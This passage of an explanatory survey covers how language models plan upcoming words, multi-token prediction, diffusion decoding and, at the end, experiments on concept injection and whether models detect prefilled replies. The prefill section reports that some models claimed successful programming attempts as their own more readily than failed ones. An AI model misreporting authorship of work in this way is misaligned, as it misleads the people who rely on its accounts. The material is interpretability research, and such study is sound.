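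Hanna and Ameisen then altered the noun features. Setting them to zero where a model had correctly written "an" made that word less likely. Multiplying them by five in cases that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. This also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so these models seem to have the same mechanism but use it less reliably. They had far fewer noun features active when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded.

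Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", although the models had about as many active noun features as when it was "an". This is probably because "a" is the default. A model needs the noun only to override it, so it can represent "teacher" before writing "a teacher" without that representation affecting the article. Correct choices of "an" are therefore better evidence of planning, and a test that pooled the two articles would understate the effect.

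### Could the noun's features raise "an" by themselves?

A sceptic could explain these results without assuming that the model plans ahead. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the model's final hidden state with a vector for that token. If the "accountant" feature happened to point partly in the direction of the vector for "an", it would raise the score of "an" as a side effect. If a general mechanism also raised the scores of both "a" and "an" wherever an article was due, the two effects together would be enough to produce the right choice.

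Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all the model's other features fixed, which left only the direct effect on the output. Removing the noun features now did less damage, and boosting them made the correct article less likely about as often as more likely, so most of their influence must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the noun features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This also suggests that the features represent the noun and influence the article only where the context calls for one.

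### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one word that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing "New" in "New York", which would not count as planning.

Hanna and Ameisen address this question with a task in which the model must choose between "is" and "are". For example, given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", it should continue with "is 1". A model would not store "is 1 dog" as a single word, and it has to do the subtraction to know that the verb should be singular. The 0.6B and 1.7B models failed to write "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. Features for the number 1 were active before the verb. Removing them made "is" less likely, and boosting them made it more likely. The small models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number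 even after the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

This is a good reply to the single-unit objection, but a model might still work out that the verb should be singular without representing the number it will write. Maar and colleagues tested this possibility in Gemma 3 27B. They asked questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and began the answer with "Now there". They steered the model at the question mark, away from questions whose answer is 3 and towards questions whose answer is 1. For the question about keys, the model wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the wrong verb alone could not explain the wrong number, and the steering must have changed something about the number itself.

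However, the keys question was an unusually good case. Across the test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the verb in 9.4% of cases and the number in 9.0%. Steering in the opposite direction changed the verb in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. Part of what steering altered in Gemma may therefore have been whether the verb should be singular or plural. With only ten test questions for each answer, the experiment shows that a planned number can influence the verb, but not how often it does.

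### Changing the answer changes the article

Maar and colleagues also tested articles directly, in all 23 of the models they had used for couplets. They chose pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other without naming it. They then steered the models near the end of the question, using the same method as for rhymes. Steering towards "heart" made the models write "heart" more often, and also made them use "a" more and "an" less, even though the article comes before the noun.

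The steering was much less effective when the question strongly suggested the original noun than when either noun would do, probably because the model could recover the answer from other tokens. The measure of article choice is also rather loose, because it counts answers that contain "a" or "an" anywhere, not just before the noun. However, the experiment applied one simple method to four families of models, and the articles shifted in the expected direction in every model.

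Neither study explains how a model gets from a noun to the right article. The rule depends on sound, but the model is trained on text, and spelling is an imperfect guide to sound ("an hour" but "a university"). *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* trained a classifier on the vectors that three small models use to represent tokens, using words whose spelling matches their sound, and then tested it on exceptions such as "hour". The classifier got 129 of 132 exceptions right, and a single direction in the vectors contained nearly all the information it used.

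The researchers then invented 500 words, each existing only as a vector, and varied them along that direction. They put each word into a Chinese sentence and had the models translate it into English. As the vector moved from the consonant end to the vowel end, the models' preference changed from "a" to "an". Because the words were new, the models could not have memorized which article went with each one.

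In these translations the model could read the noun in the Chinese sentence. In ordinary writing it has to anticipate the noun. The study's probe, which had the noun among its top five guesses about 90% of the time in the small models, managed 81.8% in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, compared with 45.1% for random tokens. To test whether the anticipated sound affects the article, the researchers used the probe to translate the sound direction into a direction $s$ in the earlier hidden state $h$, and replaced the state's component along it:

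$$\tilde{h} = h - (h^\top s)\,s + \alpha\, s$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average component in cases where the model writes the other article. The change switched the model's preferred article in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers of the small models, and in 86% of cases for the 70B model. Similar interventions worked in French and Italian, but somewhat less often.

This steering result is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. The researchers trained the probe only on places where the model was about to write "a" or "an", and a word that follows "an" nearly always begins with a vowel sound. The probe could therefore have learned to read the sound of the noun from the article the model was about to write. In that case $s$ would largely be a direction for "an" itself, which would explain why moving along it changes the article. The steering worked only in the last layers, after the layers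 where the probe could first read the noun, which fits this explanation. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions are less open to this problem because they changed features identified by the noun.

The study also included direct questions to the models about whether an invented word begins with a consonant or vowel sound. Moving the word's representation along the sound direction reliably changed the article but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. So a model can use information to choose its words without being able to use it to answer a question about them. This information was about a word in the prompt, not one the model was planning to write.

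### Starting a new line before a long word

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar look-ahead when it continues text with a fixed line width, as in old emails or scanned court rulings. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a passage whose lines were at most 50 characters wide. The current line had reached 42 characters, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit with its space and full stop. Haiku correctly predicted a line break, with a probability of 0.79.

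To do this, the model has to estimate how many characters the line already contains and how wide the earlier lines were, then subtract the first from the second to get the space left, $i$. It then has to compare $i$ with the length of the word it would otherwise write, $j$, and break the line if $j > i$. In the attribution graph, a feature that promotes "aluminum" and a feature that detects the approaching edge both fed into a third feature, which made a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Gurnee and colleagues found that $i$ and $j$ vary along nearly perpendicular directions late in the network, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, this boundary scored 0.91 at predicting line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

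When Gurnee and colleagues altered the model's estimate of the remaining space, its prediction of a line break changed accordingly. The evidence that the word's length also matters is less direct, because it comes from the graph and from how the features respond across many texts.

This case differs from "an accountant" in that "aluminum" is also a candidate for the next token. The network may just be comparing two candidates and rejecting the one that doesn't fit, which would require less foresight than preparing for a word that can only come later. But this case shows that a network can represent a word, use one of its properties to choose a different token, and write the word afterwards.

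### From one token ahead to many

Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan one task at a time. On their account, a model learns a kind of planning when it comes up often enough in training to reduce the loss and the model is large enough to spare the capacity. Their results in different tasks fit this view:

| Task | Example | Success on the less common form | Effect of altering the planned word's features |
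|---|---|---|---|
| English articles | "an accountant" | Above 80% only in the 14B model | Strong for "an", almost none for "a" |
| English verbs | "there is 1" | Perfect from 8B | Strong for "is" |
| Spanish articles | "el pulpo" (the octopus) | Never above 60%, for "la" | Little, as few such features were active |
| Chinese measure words | The unit word between "four" and "fish" | Not scored in the same way | Switched the unit word in 20% to 52% of cases, rising with size |

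The Spanish and English article tasks have nearly the same format, yet the same models had noun features for English and few for Spanish. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen3 is weaker in Spanish. Maar and colleagues found a comparable separation between tasks in Gemma 2 9B, where the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions. A model that picks the right article may therefore have no general ability to plan. Qwen3 14B, for example, does well on articles but still looks up most of its rhymes near the end of the line.

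A model writing code can also choose a token to suit a later one, as it does with "a" or "an". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B on 60 programming problems that its instruction-trained version could solve. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a later token, and if suppressing it removed that token and changed both the next token and those in between. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to add a sorting rule containing the number 1, eight tokens later. When they suppressed a feature that promotes "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

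These criteria are easier to meet than they seem. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no sorting rule and so no "1", whatever the feature represented. The main evidence linking the feature to the later token is therefore which tokens the feature promotes. Even by this standard, Gemma 2 2B switched between planning and improvising across similar problems and even from one token to the next. It showed no planning when it completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

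Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why ordinary training may encourage so little planning. During pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still reads "an" in the text at the next position, so it can predict "accountant" as if it had made no mistake. When a model writes its own text, the wrong article stays, and the Qwen3 models given the wrong article produced the intended noun at most 30% to 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers might therefore reward planning more. Comparing Qwen3's base and instruction-trained versions does not settle this. The base versions were slightly better at articles, and the instruction-trained versions were much better at "is" and "are", perhaps because their training included more arithmetic.

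## Do models built to output several tokens at once represent them more explicitly?

Multi-token prediction trains a network to predict several upcoming tokens from the same position. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the network has to predict both "an" and "accountant" before it has read either. A model trained this way outputs predictions of later tokens directly, while researchers have to use probes to extract them from other models. Diffusion language models depart further from word-by-word writing, because they can write the last word of a line before the middle.

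### Several output heads on one network

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, developed the design that much later work builds on. Most of the network, which they call the trunk, computes a hidden state at each position as usual. A set of $n$ output heads, each a further transformer layer, then reads that state. One head predicts the next token, another the token after it, and so on up to $n$ tokens ahead. The heads work in parallel, so none of them has access to what the others predict. The loss adds up their errors:

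$$L_n = -\sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct token. With $n = 1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss.

In the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", with each word treated as one token, a model with $n = 4$ heads has to predict "like", "a", "starving" and "rabbit" at "was". If the heads give these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the position adds 0.69 + 0.92 + 2.30 + 1.61 = 5.52 to the loss, whereas ordinary training would count only the 0.69. Training therefore directly rewards a hidden state at "was" that helps to predict "rabbit". In ordinary training, that reward could reach "was" only through attention from a later position. But at the line break, seven tokens before "rabbit", none of the four heads is trained to predict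 the rhyme.

The summed loss also gives more weight to tokens that determine what follows. Suppose one token is hard to guess, but the next three follow easily from it. The four heads predict the hard token once from each of the four positions before it. From those same positions, they also predict the first token after it three times, the second twice and the third once, all without having read the hard token. The loss therefore includes ten difficult predictions, compared with four for a hard token that doesn't determine later ones. Gloeckle and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results.

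The models compared had equal numbers of weights and wrote text with only the next-token head, so any gain came from the effect of the extra losses on the trunk. With seven billion weights, the model trained to predict four tokens at once solved 33.8% of a set of short programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 30.0% for the ordinary model. Models with two, six or eight heads all did worse than the one with four. Among the smallest models, those with extra heads did worse than those without. The benefit was less clear on natural language, where four-token training improved summaries but lowered scores on multiple-choice tests and school maths problems.

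### Drafting and checking

Developers also use the extra heads to speed up writing, through a method called speculative decoding. A cheap drafter proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass instead of running once per token. The check runs from left to right. Anand, Parwani and Cao (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction*, give the standard probability of accepting a drafted token $y$:

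$$\alpha(y) = \min\left\{1, \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right\}$$

Here $q(y)$ is the probability that the drafter gave the token, and $p(y)$ is the probability that the main model gives it based on the text and the drafted tokens before it. Suppose the drafter gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.8 and the main model gives it 0.6. The check accepts a drafted "rabbit" with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so the word appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, as it would without a draft. After a rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the drafter did. If the check accepts the whole draft, the main model adds one more token.

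DeepSeek brought multi-token prediction into a large deployed model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model drafts one token beyond the next, and that token passes verification 85% to 90% of the time, so the model generates text 1.8 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 80% to 90% in real-world use. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that, unlike parallel heads, DeepSeek's prediction modules are linked in a chain, so each one builds on the output of the one before.

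The chain matters because parallel heads cannot coordinate. Suppose the next two tokens are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles". Parallel heads can get the probabilities at each position exactly right and still draft "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Anand and colleagues prove that, in general, perfect forecasts of single positions can make a poor forecast of a phrase. Four heads may therefore represent four likely tokens without representing any one continuation that contains them all.

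By 2026 the technique was common. Anand and colleagues note that frontier models now ship with multi-token modules and that developers can convert ordinary models into multi-token drafters. *GLM-5* (2026) reports an accepted length of 2.76 tokens for GLM-5 and 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2, with both drafting four steps ahead on the same private prompts. Much of the recent work concerns how far ahead to draft, since a long draft wastes computation if the check rejects an early token. Anand and colleagues built a controller that chooses the draft length each round. Decoding with it was up to 4.1 times as fast as ordinary decoding, and it matched or beat a fixed draft length in eight of ten tests.

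These acceptance rates measure how closely two forecasts agree. The average chance that the check accepts a token at a given point is

$$1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| p(y) - q(y) \right|$$

which equals 1 when the drafter and the main model give every token the same probability. Neither forecast has to be confident. If both give a probability of one half to each of two words, the check accepts every draft, although nothing in the network determined which word would come up. A random draw by the drafter settled it. Gloeckle and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by accepting a drafted token only if it was the main model's top choice. On code, their check accepted an average of 2.5 out of 3 drafted tokens.

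Even under that stricter rule, a high acceptance rate may only mean that the text is predictable. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would accept nearly every draft without planning. Rates at later positions are also calculated from a selected subset of drafts, because a later token is checked only if every token before it was accepted.

### Does predicting several tokens teach a model to plan?

If the extra losses make a model represent later tokens, they should help most where an early token depends on a late one. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed such a task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph in random order. Several paths lead away from a start point, but only one reaches the goal, and the model has to write that path from start to goal. Every step after the first is easy because each later point has only one onward connection.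 To get the first step right, the model has to trace the path back from the goal before it writes anything.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, on 200,000 path-finding examples. The models fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new ones they chose the first step at random. Because ordinary training shows the network the correct earlier steps, it can fit the later ones by following connections, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. When they supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path, whether or not it led to the goal.

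Two changes to training support this account. When the models had to write the path backwards, from goal to start, they learned the task, so they were able to learn each step. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the path in the input with identical dummy tokens, which forced the network to predict every step from the prompt alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but on most graphs the networks could not even fit the training examples.

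Standard multi-token prediction does better. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on stars with two paths of five points. Ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy, which is chance, while training to predict only one extra token reached 100%. The models generated their answers with only the next-token head, so the extra head had changed how the trunk worked. Huang and colleagues proved why in a simplified two-layer network, for paths of three points. At the start point, the extra head has to predict the goal, which appears in the prompt, so the first layer learns to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the connection that leads into the goal, which gives the middle point. They saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer network on larger stars.

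The accuracy gains from multi-token training vary widely between tasks. On 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, Huang and colleagues raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5% by training on seven tokens at once. On Countdown, which asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. On a block-stacking problem, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports gains of one to six points from predicting a second token, before further changes to the method. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that multi-token training raised path-finding accuracy on long paths from 60% to 85%, but they found no consistent difference in the internal planning they measured between models trained with and without it.

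Training a model to predict several tokens at once may not be the best way to make it represent them more explicitly. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer so that its current hidden state and the next token together predict its next hidden state. They report that it planned ahead better than models trained with next-token prediction or the other methods they compared.

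Papers also disagree about how badly ordinary training fails. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) treats the star task as a textbook case that next-token training cannot learn even with enough data. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary models did learn it, although the number of examples they needed grew rapidly with the size of the star. These models also learned to predict the list of connections in the prompt, which proved critical, and they saw up to 50 million examples instead of 200,000. This suggests that such planning is hard but not impossible to learn through next-token training.

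Ordinary text rarely comes with a goal in the prompt. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) studies a task closer to rhyming, in which a model must write two sibling nodes and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, even though it is written last. The paper argues that next-token training instead teaches a model to guess the second sibling from the first, so it never learns to choose a parent in advance.

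### Writing out of order

A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masked positions. At each step, the network predicts a token for every masked position at once, using the visible text on both sides. The decoding procedure keeps some of these predictions, usually those with the highest confidence, and leaves the other positions masked. The process repeats until no masked positions remain. Much of the research uses two open models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B.

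Trainin and colleagues trained small diffusion models on the star task and found that they filled in the path from the goal back to the start, so at each step they only had to find the point before the one they had just written. When the task asked only for the first step of the path, the diffusion models could not write the later steps first, and they needed about as many examples as ordinary models. Their advantage therefore came from writing later steps early, not from a better plan in their hidden states.

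Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, tracked LLaDA's top prediction at the answer's positions on school maths problems. The correct answer was the top prediction at some point in the first half of the process in 24.2% of cases when the procedure kept the most confident predictions at each step, and in 97.2% when it kept predictions at random. They counted only problems where the final output contained the right answer, so the figures don't measure how often an early answer was wrong. The two settings also differed in block size, as the confident version filled the text in blocks of 32 tokens and the random version worked on all 256 at once.

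Li and colleagues also built a decoder that fills in all the remaining tokens at once when the top prediction is far enough ahead of the runner-up. It needed up to 3.4 times fewer steps with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that many later steps contribute little to the answer, though an early top prediction might still change. *Just on Time* (2026) applies a similar rule to each token separately.

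*Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model writes its answer. A token counts as committed once it is visible and the procedure never masks it again. On competition maths problems with 512 positions, LLaDA-8B typically committed its answer 23% of the way through the process and the middle token of its reasoning at 50%. In 73.9% of responses, it committed the answer before most of the reasoning printed ahead of it, so it wrote much of the argument around a conclusion it could no longer change. Dream-7B usually committed its answer after the reasoning, so the order depends on the model.

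Committing early can make the answer worse. In a multiple-choice version of the school maths task, Yeom and colleagues reserved one position for the answer and kept it masked for about half of the process. As a control, they held back a reasoning token that would have appeared at about the same time. Delaying the answer raised accuracy by 2.5 points more than the control in LLaDA-8B and by 13.9 points more in Dream-7B. The reserved position made all the models answer much earlier than they do in free writing, so the size of the effect may be different in ordinary use.

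Standard decoding makes each written token permanent, but some newer methods allow revision. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?*, Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with deliberate errors to teach them which tokens to replace and which to keep. On school maths problems that a small model solves by writing short programs, accuracy was 19.0% without revision, 26.5% with revision allowed throughout and 30.6% with revision allowed only once the text was 90% complete. The models kept the first token written at 98.72% of positions. The training, a limit on the number of edits and rules that protect some tokens all raise that figure, and an unchanged token may still be wrong.

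### A draft, a commitment and a hidden plan

| Form of the later word | Where it is | What it can affect | If it turns out not to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning state in an ordinary model | Hidden states at earlier positions | The words that lead up to it | The model writes another word, and the text shows no trace of the change |
| Draft token | Output of an extra head or separate drafter | Nothing before it | The check discards it and the rest of the draft |
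| Unwritten prediction in a diffusion model | Probabilities at a masked position | Nothing, unless the procedure writes it | The next step replaces it |
| Written token in a diffusion model | The text | Every position still masked, on either side | It stays, unless the method allows revision |

A draft token is easy to read but may reveal less about the hidden state than it seems to. The head that produces it is a whole transformer layer, so, like a powerful probe, it may compute "rabbit" itself rather than decode it from the hidden state.

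A draft also has no role in choosing the words before it. Speculative decoding leaves the probabilities of the main model's text unchanged only if the draft cannot influence the procedure in other ways. Anand and colleagues illustrate this with a drafter and a main model that both toss fair coins. If the system kept both drafted tosses only when the second was a 1, a 1 would appear in second place three-quarters of the time instead of half. The system therefore has to fix the length of the draft before generating any of it.

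Any planning in a multi-token model would have to take place in the trunk, whose hidden state feeds all the heads. One could test for it with an experiment like the one Lindsey and colleagues ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experimenter would change the shared state at "was" until the fourth head predicted "habit" instead of "rabbit", then check whether the next-token head switched from "like" to "a". If it did, the same state would be producing both the forecast and the next word. If only the fourth head's prediction changed, the forecast would be a by-product that doesn't affect the next word.

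If a diffusion model has already written "rabbit" at the end of a line, that word can influence every word before it, as backward planning does in an ordinary model. But the network reads the word from the text, which is closer to what Maar and colleagues call explicit planning. A prediction the model hasn't written yet is more like a hidden plan. An ordinary model can use its earlier hidden states throughout the line, but standard diffusion decoding passes only the visible text from one step to the next, so the network has to compute any unwritten plan again at each step.

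It is also easier to tell when a diffusion model commits to an answer. For an ordinary model, *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) has to track the probabilities of a fixed set of answers as the model writes and find where they stabilise before the answer begins. A diffusion model's log records the step at which each token became permanent. But Yeom and colleagues point out that the log does not show the order of the computations inside the network. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the correct answer was often the model's top prediction before the model had written it, so a diffusion model can settle on an answer before the answer appears in its text.

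## Can a model tell its own words from words put in its mouth?

Software that calls a language model can often write the opening of the model's reply, called a prefill, and have the model continue from there. The model processes a prefill exactly as it processes tokens it wrote itself, and nothing in the tokens shows who chose them. But if the model chose a word, its hidden states just before that word made it reasonably likely, whereas a word that someone else inserted may never have been likely. A model that could compare a word with those earlier states would have evidence about whether it chose the word, which someone reading only the text would not have.

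Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet, tested for this ability in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experiments use concept injection, in which experimenters add the vector for a known concept to a model's hidden states and ask whether the model notices. Because they choose the concept, they know what an accurate report would contain.

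### Injecting a concept

To make the vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state at the last token before its reply. He then subtracted the average state for 100 other words, which removes what all such requests have in common:

$$v_c = h(c) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w} h(w), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

Here $h(c)$ is the hidden state for the request about concept $c$, and the sum runs over the other words $w$. In a later conversation, the experimenter replaces each hidden state $h$ in one layer with $h'$, where $\alpha$ is the injection strength. The vector comes from a point where the model is about to talk about bread, so it may resemble the model's state when it is going to write the word "bread".

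In the main test, the prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's "mind" and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Lindsey added the vector from the line break before this question until the end of the answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, named the concept or something close to it, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes answers in which the model could have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own text.

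Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and the best injection strength. The other seven did worse, and the more capable of them were not consistently better. None of the nine models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. However, some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, also gave many false alarms, and none identified injections more often than it gave false alarms.

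In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector affected the model's words, but the model didn't report it. At high injection strengths, the models stopped answering the question and wrote about the concept instead.

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the successes. An injection might make a model answer "yes" to any question, so he also injected concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The models did not say yes more often. A model might also report a thought as a way to bring up the injected concept. To test this, he told Opus 4.1 that if it detected nothing, it could name any concept it liked, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The result depends on explaining the experiment first.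 When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

### Disowning a word

The prefill experiment concerns a word already in the conversation. Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind as it read a sentence such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn the user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident. This is weak evidence that they can tell their own words from inserted ones, since any reader can see that bread has nothing to do with a clock.

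He then ran the same conversation with the vector for "bread" added to the hidden states at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional more often. It sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind, and in one case it gave a reason and then backed away from it.

The comparison covered 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Injecting the vector for a random other word did not produce the same effect, so the disturbance alone was not the cause. Injecting the matching vector after the prefill, at the tokens of the user's follow-up question, did not produce it either. If the vector had merely made the model more inclined to approve of bread, it should have worked there too. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

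The visible text was the same in every condition, so the change in the answer must come from the hidden states at the sentence. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other models. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, which suggests the two abilities depend on different mechanisms.

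### Intention or fit?

Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide whether it meant a word. It could work out again from the text what it would have said, or it could consult the prediction it computed before the word appeared. These methods differ only in degree, because even the text reaches later positions only through hidden states, which stay close to the words themselves in low layers. The injection went into a middle layer, so the states below it were still those of the sentence about the clock. A model that judged the word from those layers alone would have continued to disown it, so Opus 4.1 seems to use the results of its earlier processing.

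Those results may not reflect an intention. A network that predicts text benefits from tracking how likely each token was, since a surprising token may mean that later text will be hard to predict too. Lindsey suggests that attention heads compare the word in the reply with the prediction stored at earlier positions. Such heads could do the same for text the model did not write, such as a sentence in a novel. Injecting "bread" would change the stored prediction so that the word matched it, and the model would then answer that it had meant to write the word.

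A chatbot's predictions and intentions are hard to separate in its own replies, because its words are drawn from its predictions. Testing whether the model treats its own replies differently from other text could separate them. An experimenter could put "bread" into another person's message, inject the vector before it, and ask the model whether that person had meant to write it. If the model's answer changed as it does for its own replies, the experiment would have found a general sense of whether a word fits its context.

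G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether a general surprise signal explains such judgements. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, which internally represents how unlikely the latest token was under its own predictions. Steering towards higher surprise made the model less certain about what came next.

The researchers paired open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as a request to describe haggis. They gave the model the open request, started its reply with "Haggis is", and had it finish the answer and then judge whether someone had prefilled the reply. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the information that attention reads from the request with the corresponding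 information from the haggis request. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The reverse also worked. When the model had freely chosen a topic and the researchers swapped in the other request, they could lead it to call its own answer prefilled in all eight subjects, if the swap came at the right time. The swap could come as late as the moment the model began to assess its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to judge whether the answer was its own.

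G. and Lindsey then divided the effect of the swap into a part along the directions for surprise and uncertainty and a remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the full effect. Llama's verdict therefore does not depend on the surprise and uncertainty signal, which rules out the simplest version of the fit explanation for this model.

A model that only checked whether the reply answered the request would still give the same verdicts, because the swap replaced the whole request along with any plan the model had formed. After the swap, the request available to later tokens was something like "Describe haggis", and "Haggis is" is a good start to that answer, while a paragraph about pizza is not. A better test would change only the chosen topic within the states for the open request, leaving the request itself unchanged.

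### Clues in the text

A model may not need its earlier states to detect a prefill. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studied detection using low-stakes preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games, on which the model gave the same answer to seven rewordings of the question. The researchers inserted text arguing for the other option, then asked the model whether anyone had prefilled its earlier words. Claude Opus 4.5 said yes in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was, and never said yes when it had written the words itself.

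The model also often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. Across models, flagging the text and returning to the usual preference were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). Rewording the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to flag it, but had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their own preference.

On records of programming work, Wang and colleagues found that some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models, were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in GPT-5.2's messages. An outside reader could use all of these clues, so a model's success at spotting prefills is not by itself evidence that it can access its earlier states. The clues don't explain Lindsey's result, though, because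 the text there stayed the same.

### Detection in open models

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) made the detection test more like the prefill experiment by asking about an earlier state. They injected a concept into the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a first exchange whose wording they had fixed, then removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. Because the vector was gone and the wording was fixed, the model could get information about the injection only through attention to the earlier positions.

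When the model was given a short description of the experiment, its average probability of answering "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Adding a document that explained how a transformer's earlier states remain available to later positions, and that included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, raised the probability to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. In the first condition, the model's answers alone would have suggested that it could not detect injections.

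The signal seems to be present inside the network before it reaches the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers and found that, after an injection, "yes" became much more likely around layers 58 to 62 of 64. The last two or three layers then greatly weakened the signal.

Results with other prompts make it doubtful that the document taught the model where to look. The model did better when asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" than when given the accurate description. It did best when meaningless filler text was added to that question, with an accuracy of 84%, averaged over trials with and without an injection, against 50% for chance. Telling the model, falsely, that researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from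 75.2% to 37.9%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Macar, Yang and colleagues, traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept vector. Under the standard prompt, the model gives no false alarms. It has a set of "gate" features that promote the answer "No" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injected vector activates some of a very large number of "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it. These suppress the gates, which weakens the default "No" and allows the model to answer "Yes". Resetting the gates to their no-injection values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers prefilled the claim to have detected a concept, the model could still name it in 46.2% of cases, compared with 57.7% before the reset.

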